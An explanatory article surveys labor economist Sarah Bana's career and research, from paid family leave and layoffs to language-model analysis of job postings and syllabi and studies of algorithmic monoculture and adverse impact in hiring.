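# Sarah Bana: Career and Research on Skills, Hiring and AI, to 2026

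## Career and early research on family leave and layoffs

Sarah H. Bana is a labor economist who studies how new technology changes the skills people use at work, the way firms hire and the jobs open to applicants. Since August 2026 she has been an assistant professor in the Department of Management at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). LSE lists job postings, university syllabi, payroll records and the records of hiring algorithms among the data she works with. Her first papers dealt mainly with new parents and workers whose plant or company had closed, and had little to do with technology.

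### Career

Bana earned a bachelor's degree in quantitative economics from the University of California, Irvine, in 2010, and worked until 2013 as a research assistant at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. After a master's degree at Georgetown University, she completed her doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2019. She then held postdoctoral posts at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy for a year from June 2019 and at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab for two years from July 2020. She was an assistant professor of management science at Chapman University in California from August 2022 to July 2026, and has also been a digital fellow of the Stanford lab since 2022.

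These dates come from the curriculum vitae Bana keeps at LSE. Some online biographies, including Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Sarah Bana* and Chapman University's *Dr. Sarah Bana*, are out of date and still list her at Chapman.

### Some tools of the trade

Economists can rarely assign people at random to a layoff or to a larger benefit, so they look for a *natural experiment*, an outside event or rule that changes conditions for some people but not for similar others. Comparing the two groups gives the effect. *Fixed effects* make these comparisons fairer by controlling for everything constant about a group, such as an employer, a place or a year. For instance, a study of layoffs with fixed effects for state and year compares workers who lost their jobs in the same year, after allowing for lasting differences between states.

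*Occupation codes* come from the US government's Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). A two-digit code identifies a broad group, such as 43 for office and administrative support, and a six-digit code identifies a detailed occupation, such as 43-9022 for word processors and typists. *O\*NET* is the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and skills in each occupation.

Bana, Bedard and Rossin-Slater (2018) released their study of paid family leave as a *working paper* two years before the journal version. A working paper is circulated before a journal has accepted it, and its findings can change before publication. In the August 2018 abstract of *The impacts of paid family leave benefits*, they reported a small rise in employment one to two years after leave. The abstract of the published article does not include this finding; there, the team reported that mothers more often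 returned to the same employer.

### Does a larger benefit lengthen family leave?

In July 2004, California became the first US state to offer paid family leave. Combined with the state's older disability insurance, the program gives a mother with an uncomplicated birth up to 16 weeks of partly paid leave. Supporters expect such programs to keep women attached to their jobs, while opponents fear that paid time away weakens that attachment and raises employers' costs. Research on unemployment insurance gave some support to the opponents' concern, since benefits that are 10 percent higher are associated with claims that last 3 to 20 percent longer.

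In *The Impacts of Paid Family Leave Benefits* (2020), Bana, Kelly Bedard and Maya Rossin-Slater separated the effect of the size of the weekly payment from the effects of the rest of the program. Bedard taught at Santa Barbara and sat on Bana's dissertation committee; Rossin-Slater is a health and labor economist at Stanford. Women on high benefits also earn more than women on low benefits and differ from them in many other ways, so comparing the two groups would not have isolated the effect of the payment. Bana and her coauthors used a *regression kink design*, a natural experiment that relies on a bend in a payment rule.

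During the years of the study, California replaced 55 percent of a claimant's past earnings up to a maximum. Each extra dollar of past earnings raised the benefit by 55 cents until the benefit reached that maximum. Women with earnings just below and just above that point are much alike, so without the rule any link between their earnings and their leave should be smooth there. If the size of the benefit affects leave, the line relating earnings to leave will bend where the benefit stops rising.

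In this example with invented numbers, benefits reach their cap at weekly earnings of $1,000, and higher earners tend to return to work sooner whatever benefit they receive, by 0.1 weeks for each extra $100 of earnings.

| Weekly earnings (invented) | Weekly benefit | Weeks of leave if the benefit has no effect | Weeks of leave if a larger benefit lengthens leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $440 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
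| $900 | $495 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| $1,000 | $550 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| $1,100 | $550 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| $1,200 | $550 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

In the third column leave falls steadily and there is no bend at $1,000. In the last column it rises by 0.1 weeks per $100 below the cap and falls by 0.1 weeks above it. The estimate of the effect is one change of slope divided by another:

effect = (slope of leave below the cap − slope above it) ÷ (slope of benefit below the cap − slope above it)

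Here that is (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ (55 − 0), or about 0.0036 weeks for each extra dollar of weekly benefit. An extra $10 a week would lengthen leave by roughly a quarter of a day. The team used the logarithm of the benefit, which puts the result in percentage terms. They estimated the denominator from the data because recorded benefits did not follow the formula exactly.

The method fails if something else also changes slope at the cap, or if women arrange their earnings to land on one side of it. Bana and her co-authors found no bunching of claimants around the cap in the pooled data, and no change in slope there for age or employer size. They also ran the analysis at 150 false caps. These produced no significant effects on length of leave, but some produced significant effects on employment after leave, which makes the employment estimates less trustworthy than the rest.

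Their records covered every California family leave claim from 2005 to 2014, linked to quarterly earnings. The widest sample included 240,541 women aged 20 to 44 who were making a first claim to care for a new child and had quarterly earnings within $10,000 of the cap. A narrower sample, with earnings within $5,000 of the cap, included 104,016 women, who took almost 12 weeks of leave on average.

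A larger benefit did not lengthen leave. Depending on the specification, Bana and colleagues could rule out that a 10 percent rise in the benefit lengthened leave by more than 0.3 to 2.1 percent. Most of the women used less than their full allowance, so the limit on weeks does not explain the result.

The evidence on later employment is less precise. In nearly all specifications the team found no significant effect, but the range of uncertainty ran from a 3.3 percent fall in the likelihood of working to a 0.8 percent rise. Among women who were working again two quarters after the claim, a 10 percent higher benefit raised the chance of being with the old employer by 0.3 to 4.2 percentage points, from a base of 88 percent. This comparison leaves out women who had stopped working, and when the team counted everyone, the effect was no longer significant. The evidence for a rise in later claims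 is stronger. The chance of another claim within three years rose by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, from a base of 23 percent. More births may explain part of this rise, but the team had no birth records to check.

These findings apply to women earning near the cap, which was around the 92nd percentile of female earnings in California. Low-paid mothers could respond quite differently, because another $50 a week may determine whether they can afford to stay at home at all.

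### The employer's part

The kink study included only women who had already claimed benefits, which many eligible workers never do. In a 2014 poll, ten years after the program began, just 36 percent of California's registered voters had heard of it, and many workers learn of such benefits from their employer. An employer can tell workers about the program and make it easy to take leave, but it can also deny promotions to those who do.

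In *Unequal Use of Social Insurance Benefits*, Bana, Bedard and colleagues (2022) measured how much claims for family leave and short-term disability insurance vary with the kind of firm a person works for. Jenna Stearns, an economist at the University of California, Davis, had joined the team. State records contain no measure of workplace culture, so the team instead used each firm's *pay premium*, the extra amount it pays compared with what the same people would earn elsewhere. The *Journal of Econometrics* published the article in 2023.

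To estimate it they split each worker's earnings into parts:

log earnings = worker fixed effect + firm fixed effect + quarter fixed effect + remainder

The worker effect captures whatever a person carries from job to job, such as skill. The firm effect is the premium. Following people who change jobs makes it possible to separate the two. If workers who move from firm A to firm B gain about 10 percent, and those who move the other way lose about as much, B pays a premium of roughly 10 percent over A. The team then related each firm's premium to its yearly number of claims, allowing for firm size, industry, year and the share of women in the industry. The sample covered 2,709,253 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) between 2004 and 2014.

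Firms with a pay premium one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between firms, had about 57 percent more claims. The difference was greatest for the lowest-paid quarter of workers within a firm, whose claims more than doubled, and small or even slightly negative for the best-paid quarter. By the team's rough calculation, disability claims would rise by 25 percent and family leave claims by 29 percent if every firm had the claim rates of the top third in its industry and size class.

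For a given number of claims, a firm premium one standard deviation higher was also associated with 21 percent more women and 24 percent more men returning to the same firm within five quarters. In manufacturing, however, women at high-premium firms made fewer claims.

The link between a firm's pay premium and leave claims is well established, but it is harder to say how much of it is due to the employer. The records lacked hours, education and, for anyone who never claimed, age and sex. People likely to need leave might also choose better-paying firms. To test for this, Bana and colleagues looked at workers who had moved up from a low-premium firm and found them no more likely to claim than colleagues who had come from another high-premium firm. The result also held when the team compared whole industries, where workers choosing a job for its leave is less of a concern. Controlling for staff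 turnover, firm growth and the average skill of the workforce reduced the estimate but did not eliminate it. The team attributed the rest mostly to culture and management, but this is an inference because they could not observe either.

### Layoffs and the worker's occupation

Both leave studies were part of Bana's dissertation, *Three Essays on Vulnerable Workers* (Bana, 2019). According to Stanford HAI's *Sarah Bana*, the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organization, gave her an honorable mention for it in 2019. Bana wrote the remaining essay, "Identifying Vulnerable Displaced Workers", alone. Displaced workers are people who lose a job because a firm or plant closes. On average, their earnings losses are large and lasting, but some recover far better than others. Bana wanted to know whether the state of a worker's occupation at the time of the layoff could explain the difference.

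Earlier research had pointed to the worker's industry. Bana suspected that this partly reflected the data. Employers report their industry every year for unemployment insurance, whereas the main government survey of occupations pools three years of responses and cannot show short-run swings. She therefore predicted each occupation's growth in each state from the industries that employ it:

predicted growth = sum over industries of (share of the occupation's jobs in the state that are in the industry × the industry's growth in the rest of the country)

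Suppose 60 percent of a state's machine repairers work in factories and 40 percent in hospitals. If factory employment in other states falls by 10 percent and hospital employment there grows by 5 percent, the predicted change for machine repairers is −6 + 2, or −4 percent. The measure excludes the worker's own state so that the closure that ended the worker's job doesn't affect it.

She matched these rates to 5,975 people in the Displaced Workers Survey, a supplement to the government's monthly household survey. All had lost full-time jobs between 2001 and 2013 and had not moved house since. Her comparisons controlled for state, year of layoff, broad occupation group, and personal traits such as age and education.

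Workers whose occupation had a growth rate about four percentage points (one standard deviation) lower were out of work 16.1 percent longer and earned 9.2 percent less per week in their next job. Bana compares this earnings loss to the short-run cost of graduating from college in a typical recession. Workers from shrinking occupations were also more likely to change occupations.

When Bana included occupation growth and industry growth in the same model, without controls for occupation group, the estimate for time out of work was ten times as large for occupation growth as for industry growth. She interprets this to mean that displaced workers' difficulties have more to do with their skills than with the goods or services they used to produce. The contrast is based only on time out of work, because the two measures overlapped too much to separate their effects on earnings.

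Even this result is somewhat uncertain. The survey gives time out of work only for people who had found a job again, about 70 percent of the sample, so the 16.1 percent is best read as a figure for that group. When Bana added the others, using an estimated minimum duration, the effect held up in the simpler comparison but became much smaller and statistically insignificant once she controlled for occupation group. She suggests that this version of the test may have had too little statistical power.

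Bana concludes that because states have limited money for re-employment help, they should use occupation in deciding who gets it. Some states, however, did not record the occupation of people claiming unemployment benefits.

Bana has since studied layoffs from the employer's side in a working paper with Jacob Morris, *Estimating the Cost of Advance Notice for Firms Conducting Mass Layoffs*. Since February 1989, US law has required larger employers to warn affected workers at least 60 days before a potential mass layoff, to give them time to look for other work or retrain (Cleveland Fed, 2024).

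## Reading skills from job postings and syllabi

Bana's study of displaced workers assigned the same growth rate to everyone in a given occupation, state and year. But two jobs with the same occupation code can involve quite different work. O\*NET describes only the typical job in each code, and its yearly updates usually cover just some occupations. Surveys of individual workers give more detail but reach few people. In *Using Language Models to Understand Wage Premia* (2021), Bana cites one with 1,333 respondents and notes that detecting rare characteristics requires a large sample. While at MIT and Stanford, she turned to job postings, in which employers describe each job in their own words.

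### From job2vec to work2vec

Bana worked on the first project with Daniel Rock, Sebastian Steffen and Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. *job2vec* calls survey-based measures "too static and coarse" for a fast-changing labor market and presents a system that uses the full text of a job posting. The team renamed it work2vec after learning that job2vec was a trademark.

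Their data came from Burning Glass Technologies, a company that gathers job postings from more than 40,000 websites and labels almost all of them with a six-digit occupation code. The collection held 206.6 million US postings from 2010 to 2019. Counting words in the postings would be of limited use, because "machine" means different things in "operate machine" and "machine learning".

The team therefore used BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT learned from Wikipedia and a large collection of books by predicting hidden words from the words around them. It gives each word a list of 768 numbers that depends on the context. The list for "python" should be close to those for other programming languages in text about debugging code, and to those for other snakes in text about reptiles.

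A posting goes through the system in four steps:

1. The system takes the first 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is roughly 380 words of English.
2. BERT turns each token into its 768 numbers.
3. Further layers look for telling patterns in short runs of tokens and keep the strongest match for each pattern.
4. A last layer turns these matches into a probability for each of 824 occupations or, in a second version of the model, into a salary.

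The team left BERT itself unchanged and trained only the layers added to it, which kept the computing costs down.

The model predicted the exact occupation for about 60 percent of postings it had not seen before, and the correct occupation was among its top five predictions for nearly 80 percent. Some of its mistakes were between similar jobs, such as library technicians and clerical library assistants, which the official system puts in different broad groups. The occupation labels from Burning Glass also contain errors, so even a perfect model would not have scored 100 percent.

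Bana and her co-authors then used the model's uncertainty to measure how distinct occupations are. If the postings for an occupation resemble those for several others, the model will spread its probabilities widely. *Entropy* puts a number on this spread:

entropy of a prediction = −(sum over occupations of p × ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to an occupation. The entropy is 0.17 if the model gives 97 percent to one occupation and 1 percent to each of three others, and 1.39 if it gives 25 percent to each of the four. The average entropy over all the postings in an occupation shows how hard that occupation is to recognize.

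A model trained on 2019 postings gave much less certain predictions for postings from 2010 than for those from 2019. The team concluded that the language used for different occupations had become more distinct, especially in management, computing and sales, and suggested that work had become more specialized. The language for teaching, science, security and production jobs became less distinct.

But the evidence for a general trend is thin. Models tend to do best on postings from their own training year, and a model trained on 2010 postings showed little change over time. Its predictions for 2010 postings were also about as certain as the 2019 model's predictions for 2019 postings. If occupations had become easier to tell apart, the 2019 model's predictions should have been more certain. When the team presented the work at the American Economic Association's 2023 session *Advances in Machine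 Learning on Online Job Postings*, their abstract no longer reported a general trend, only that occupations had changed at very different rates.

The abstract still included the finding that the variety of jobs had grown. The team treated each posting as a point, with its 824 probabilities as coordinates, and estimated the size of the region the points enclosed. This "jobspace" was about 37.5 percent larger in 2019 than in 2010. Some of the growth probably occurred because employers moved ads for more kinds of jobs online during those years.

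### How much of a salary is in the wording?

In her solo paper, Bana used the same approach to predict pay. Most postings do not show a salary, but recruiters often enter one on the job site when they post the job. Greenwich.HR, a labor market data company, collects these figures, and Bana matched them to the text of Burning Glass postings by employer, job title and date. She trained the model on 855,477 postings from April to December 2019 and tested it on another 214,281.

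She compared it with simpler models that use only the occupation, the metropolitan area or the skills that Burning Glass had tagged in each posting:

| Information in the model | Share of salary variation explained | Typical error (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 59.0% | 0.330 |
| Occupation by metropolitan area | 69.5% | 0.317 |
| Occupation, area and 28 broad skill groups | 72.8% | 0.269 |
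| Occupation, area and 648 detailed skill groups | 76.5% | 0.249 |
| Text of the posting | 87.4% | 0.181 |

The errors are in *log points*, differences between the natural logarithms of two salaries. A difference of 0.01 log points is about 1 percent. For larger differences, the percentage is e to the power of the difference, minus one, so 0.181 log points is about 20 percent and 0.317 is about 37 percent. The text model's typical error was 42.9 percent lower than that of the model using occupation by metropolitan area. Explaining 87 percent of the variation means that the model accounts for most of the differences in pay between postings, not that it gets 87 percent of salaries right.

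Bana infers from the comparison that context matters for pay, beyond the list of skills. This is plausible, but some of the gain may have little to do with skills. Postings often describe the employer, and some firms pay more than others for the same people, as her own work on family leave assumed.

The size of the gain also differs between versions of the paper. The 87 percent comes from the December 2021 draft. In the abstract on the Stanford lab's website, titled *work2vec*, Bana gives 73 percent, 12 points more than occupation and location explain.

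### Putting a price on a certificate

A model with 110 million parameters does not come with a price list for skills. To get one, Bana used *text injection*, a method she had developed with Brynjolfsson, Rock and Steffen. It consists of adding a phrase to a posting, running the posting through the model again and comparing the two predictions:

premium = average over postings of (predicted log salary with the phrase − predicted log salary without it)

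The four had already tried this on occupations. Adding a sentence that offered full-time remote work shifted the predictions toward managerial jobs and away from many repair and manufacturing jobs, which gave them a rough index of the work people can do from home.

Bana applied the method to nine career certificates from a list of in-demand credentials on the job site Indeed. She first added each certificate to 40,631 random postings. She then narrowed the comparison to occupations where at least one employer had asked for the certificate in early 2019, because a business analysis certificate is of little use to a truck driver.

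In the relevant occupations, the average predicted log salary was 11.086 (about $65,250) without the IIBA Agile Analysis Certification and 11.133 (about $68,390) with it, a premium of 0.047 log points, or about $3,140 a year. The certificate costs $450 to $575, which a worker would recover in a little over two months if the premium were real. The premium for the Cisco Certified Internetwork Expert (CCIE), a prestigious networking credential, was only 0.013 log points, or about $750 a year, while the exam fees are at least $2,050. For more than a quarter of the postings, the model predicted no gain from the CCIE.

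| Certificate | Fees | Average predicted premium in relevant occupations (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified Associate in Project Management | $225–$300 | 0.048 |
| IIBA Agile Analysis | $450–$575 | 0.047 |
| Certified Business Analysis Professional | $475–$575 | 0.016 |
| Cisco Certified Internetwork Expert | $2,050 | 0.013 |
| Cisco Certified Network Professional | $300 | 0.012 |
| Project Management Professional | $405–$555 | 0.011 |
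| Certified in Logistics, Transportation and Distribution | $475–$625 | 0.010 |
| Certified in Production and Inventory Management | $495–$690 | 0.008 |
| Certified Supply Chain Professional | $695–$969 | 0.005 |

Bana found no correlation between what a certificate costs and the salary premium it brings. Her estimates are far below some of the sellers' claims. The Project Management Institute advertises that US project professionals with its main certificate have a median salary 25 percent higher than those without it, while her model predicts a premium of about 1 percent.

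Neither figure measures the causal return to earning the certificate. The institute compares people who may differ in experience and ability. Bana's model compares two versions of a text, and passing an exam does not by itself move a worker into a job whose posting mentions it. The model's estimates may also reflect associations, since postings that contain the word "agile" may pay well for other reasons. Bana says the term, rather than the certificate, may account for part of the effect. The small premium for the CCIE could instead be too low, because a posting for a senior network engineer may already signal high pay without naming the certificate.

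The standard errors are tiny, 0.00025 log points in one case, but they account only for the choice of postings, not the chance that the model is wrong. The method also suits only small changes to a job. Bana rules it out for occupational licenses because a physician without a license cannot do most of a physician's work.

The draft also reports identical full-sample results for three different certificates, apparently because of a copying error, so the figures for the relevant occupations are safer to use.

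In Stanford HAI's *Words Matter* (2022), Bana said that such estimates could help workers choose training, employers know when to retrain staff and policymakers see which skills are losing value. She hoped for a web application where people could look up the value of a new skill or a move to another city. The estimates are best treated as a first screen for such decisions, followed by a proper comparison of similar workers.

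Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language, have long surpassed BERT and can process whole postings rather than just the first 512 tokens. Bana still listed both the joint paper and the solo paper as working papers in August 2026.

### Hiring after a data breach

Postings also show how employers react to events. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, by Bana, Brynjolfsson, Steffen, Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang, examines whether companies that lose data then seek security staff. *MIS Quarterly* published the article in 2025, but the details of the method and most of the numbers here come from the June 2022 working version.

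The team took breach announcements from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which collects them mainly from state and federal authorities. They linked these to Burning Glass postings by matching similar names and addresses, then checked the likely matches by hand. The resulting sample had 1,435 organizations with a breach and 87,628 without one.

Breached firms were much larger on average, so comparing the two groups directly would have been unfair. The team used *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the share of breached firms advertising a security job in a given month rises from 30 to 34 percent, while the share among other firms rises from 10 to 12 percent. The estimated effect is 4 − 2, or 2 percentage points. Fixed effects for firm, year and industry season made the comparison more precise.

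In the six months after a breach was announced, the chance that the affected firm advertised at least one cybersecurity job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points more than at other firms. The effect was 1.3 points in the first quarter and 3.4 in the second. The chance of advertising a legal or public relations job rose by the same 2.1 points. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), an earlier version of the article, found that firms recruited public relations staff sooner than security staff, and the published article also reports that they often did so.

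Two checks support the view that breaches caused the rise in security hiring. The rise was larger, at 3.6 points, after hacks and card fraud, and there was none at firms that had lost only laptops or paper files. Breached firms also did not advertise more jobs unrelated to the breach, so general growth is unlikely to explain the rise.

The response is nevertheless small. In the published article, it averages $61,961 a year in extra wages for security, public relations and legal workers. This figure could understate what firms do, because job postings do not show whether a company trained its own staff or hired an outside contractor. Firms whose breaches drew a sharp rise in news coverage and online searches shifted their hiring toward security and away from law and public relations. The team suggests that public attention gives companies a reason to fix the underlying problem, but that few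 breaches attract enough of it.

### What universities teach

Job postings show which skills employers want. With Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, Bana studied college courses, a major source of skills. In *Connecting higher education to workplace activities and earnings*, Chau, Bana and colleagues (2023) used about 1.4 million US syllabi from 2008 to 2017, taken from the Open Syllabus Project, a nonprofit archive.

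The team compared each course description with O\*NET's 2,070 *detailed work activities*, short phrases such as "design integrated computer systems". They scored each pair from 0 to 1 using fastText, an older tool than BERT that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. The average scores for each major made sense. In a comparison of accounting and medicine, financial analysis stood out for accounting and treating patients for medicine.

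Chau and colleagues found that these activities slightly improved predictions of graduates' average first-year earnings by major and university. A model with majors alone explained 67.7 percent of the variation, and one with taught activities explained 68.4 percent. When the model also included university rankings and region, adding activities raised the figure from 75.7 to 76.1 percent. The activities were more useful within some majors. Compared with a model using region alone, they cut the prediction error by 27.2 percent in business but by only 4.2 percent in psychology.

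The earnings results do not show that adding a topic to a course would raise pay. Students choose their universities, and those who choose a demanding program may have earned more anyway. First-year earnings also leave out most of a career. The team adds that O\*NET may fit some subjects poorly, since its designers meant it to describe workers.

They predicted changes in teaching more successfully. Activities that often appear together in syllabi across all subjects tended to spread together within a subject. Using these links raised the share of changes between 2008 and 2017 that they could explain from 19.1 to 24.4 percent. For instance, economics courses might take up machine learning because they already teach linear regression, which computer science courses often present as an example of machine learning.

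Javadian Sabet, Bana and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Skill Atlas*, extended the work to 3,162,747 syllabi from 2,761 US institutions and released the results as a public dataset. Frank and Renzhe Yu of Columbia University were the other authors. Their method works on sentences instead of whole descriptions:

1. Software splits the syllabus into sentences.
2. Lists of key phrases filter out material about attendance, office hours and plagiarism, and keep sentences about learning. This removes about 86 percent of the text and leaves a median of 12 sentences.
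3. SBERT, a version of BERT for whole sentences, turns each remaining sentence and each O\*NET activity into 768 numbers.
4. The program measures how closely each sentence matches each activity, on a scale from −1 to 1, and keeps the best match as the course's score.

If three sentences score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 for an activity, the course gets 0.7. This makes long and short syllabi easier to compare, but a course that mentions a subject once can score as high as one that spends a whole term on it. Some activities, such as "maintain student records", also score highly in almost every subject. The team suggests dividing an activity's share of a field's total score by its share across all fields, so that a result above 1 means the activity is distinctive to that field.

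Their contract with the archive bars them from publishing results for individual syllabi, so each of the dataset's 281,153 records is an average for one field at one institution in one year. Researchers can use it to compare nursing programs at two colleges, for example, but not two nursing courses at the same college.

The archive covers about 5 percent of the courses taught in the United States. Earlier research found the collection broadly representative by field and course level, with slightly too many syllabi from the most selective universities. It is less balanced by state and type of college. Texas accounts for 27.9 percent of the syllabi and California for 17.8 percent, and for-profit colleges contribute almost none. Coverage before 2000 is sparse. About a quarter of the syllabi duplicate another from the same institution, field and year, often because several courses share the same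 content.

The Atlas is more reliable for studying national trends after 2000 and at public and nonprofit colleges. Even for those years and colleges, a syllabus records what an instructor planned to teach, not what students learned. Bana, Frank and others have since used syllabi to study the prospects of graduates around the release of ChatGPT.

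## How hiring algorithms treat applicants

Besides studying what employers ask for in job postings, Bana has worked with several computer scientists and a philosopher to study what happens to the people who apply. Many employers buy their screening software from the same few companies. This can lead to *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Critics fear that the same people will then be rejected everywhere.

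Suppose two employers each reject 40 percent of their applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, both will reject 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4) of the people who apply to both. This rate is the *independence baseline*. If the employers use the same algorithm with the same information, that share rises to 40 percent. Each employer's rejection rate is 40 percent in either case, so seeing the difference requires tracking applicants across employers.

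### Shared failures in commercial systems

The group's first study with Bana applied this baseline to AI products outside hiring. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an existing audit of commercial systems that recognize spoken commands, emotions in faces or the sentiment of a text. The audit covered three systems for each task, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, across eleven datasets from 2020 to 2022. The team counted *systemic failures*, the items that all three systems got wrong.

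On one set of 2,000 speech recordings, the three systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent. If their errors were unrelated, all three would fail on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent. In all eleven datasets, shared failures were more common than they would be if errors were unrelated.

Improvements to one system did little to reduce the failures shared by all three. When a system improved, only about 10 percent of its newly correct answers were on items that the other two had got wrong, although such items made up 27 percent of those it could have fixed. In one case, Amazon's system corrected 78 shared failures and created 78 new ones.

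Toups and colleagues also compared two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did, so people can produce the same pattern without shared software. The models' overlap varied with skin color: they failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin color.

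The systems may fail together because some items are harder than others. On photographs of faces, they failed together more often when human labelers disagreed about the emotion, but they also failed together on some faces that people found easy. The team calculated that difficulty alone could explain the overlap only if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They could not test whether the systems shared training data or components, because the companies disclose too little. The study established that failures overlap, but it did not establish that monoculture is the cause.

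### Four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used data from a single vendor of hiring algorithms, pymetrics, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Rishi Bommasani (Stanford), Bana (then at Chapman) and the philosopher Kathleen Creel (Northeastern) contributed equally to the paper. They presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The data agreement let pymetrics ask the team to remove confidential information, but not veto or edit the research.

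The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 through December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

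The model scores each new applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5, so an applicant with 0.49 gets the same result as one with 0.10. On average, it did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications. The team counted these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read them all.

It is less certain how many employers screen this way. Bommasani and colleagues put the share at over 90 percent of US employers, citing a 2021 survey. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, write that 63 percent of the employers in the same survey used recruitment software, and that over 90 percent of those used it to filter or rank candidates. That is roughly six in ten of all the employers surveyed.

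### The four-fifths test

Under US employment guidelines, a hiring process has *adverse impact* on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result.

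But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling can hide a gap. In this example with invented numbers, one position fails the test and the other treats both groups alike:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.67 |
| B | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 0.83 |

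When positions A and B are combined, the equal treatment at B makes the overall gap small enough to pass. That does not help applicants for position A.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.62 percent showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32 percent against Asian applicants. Both figures are corrected for running many tests, which can produce apparent gaps by chance. Without that correction, the share for Black applicants is 17.6 percent. Gender gaps were much rarer, with 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men.

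The affected positions received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the algorithms for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed this stage. The equivalent number for Asian applicants is 29,320.

Only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race, and the team left out positions where fewer than 30 did. The 10.62 percent is therefore 82 of the 772 positions the team could test for Black applicants, not a share of all 1,746. The total number of people affected is an undercount because of the missing data, but the share among the untested positions could be higher or lower.

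The games contain no names or other obvious clues to race, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model before use. The results show that adverse impact can occur despite both precautions. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The team could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same business need.

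### No recommendation anywhere

*Systemic rejection* here means that an applicant is recommended for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10 percent of people who applied to four positions and 4 percent of those who applied to ten. The rate was above the independence baseline at every number of applications the team examined. The team calculated the baseline from the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, so a preference for selective jobs does not explain the excess.

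The 4 percent figure represents only about 20 applicants, because just 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four positions is firmer because it covers 35,712 people, of whom about 3,600 (10 percent) got no recommendation. If the four decisions had been unrelated and made at the average rejection rate, roughly 3 percent would have got none. About 84 percent of all applicants applied to only one position, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly.

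Employers shared 42 of the models, so an applicant assessed with the same model at two companies got the same score twice, though this happened to very few people. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for 330 days. Models that weight those results similarly will tend to produce the same decision.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms between 2019 and 2021. The firms did not all use the same screening vendor. The team treated résumés with the same name and personal traits as one applicant and counted how often applicants received no callback. Among applicants with two applications, 58.2 percent received none, against a baseline of 57.7 percent. Over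 the whole experiment, the team found no significant departure from the baseline. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may result from centralized screening.

This comparison is weakened by the fact that Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers who value the same abilities would reject some of the same people more often than chance, even if they judged them independently. The pymetrics data have no separate measure of applicant quality, so they cannot show how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

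The team also asked whether people could have escaped rejection by applying more widely. They had pymetrics run the game results of 1,000 random applicants through 495 models and obtained usable results for 939. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models. Nobody applies to 495 jobs, so the team then counted only models that shared an applicant with a model that had screened the person. For example, if models X and Y had both screened one applicant, Y counted as an option for everyone screened by X. This gave each person an average of 145 models, compared with the average of 1.23 that had actually screened them.

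With random draws from these options, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1 percent, whereas they would have needed 10 under the baseline. Most people would get a recommendation much sooner, and 0.1 percent of 939 is less than one person, so the 25 is best read as a rough figure for the unluckiest applicants. A recommendation only brings an application to a recruiter's attention, so getting an interview could take many more attempts.

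### The team's recommendations

Bommasani and colleagues make four recommendations, mainly for the United States:

1. Regulators and auditors should measure adverse impact for each position. New York City requires bias audits under its Local Law 144, but the example calculation in its guidance appears to merge data from different employers.
2. Agencies should strengthen their surveillance of the labor market to detect systemic rejection. Employers' current reports on the makeup of their workforce do not follow applicants between firms, so agencies might use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records.
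3. Agencies should monitor how far employers depend on the same algorithms. Besides its effects on applicants, a shared vendor could disrupt hiring at thousands of employers through an outage, or weaken competition between them.
4. Legislators should consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to their data, as the European Union does for very large online platforms.

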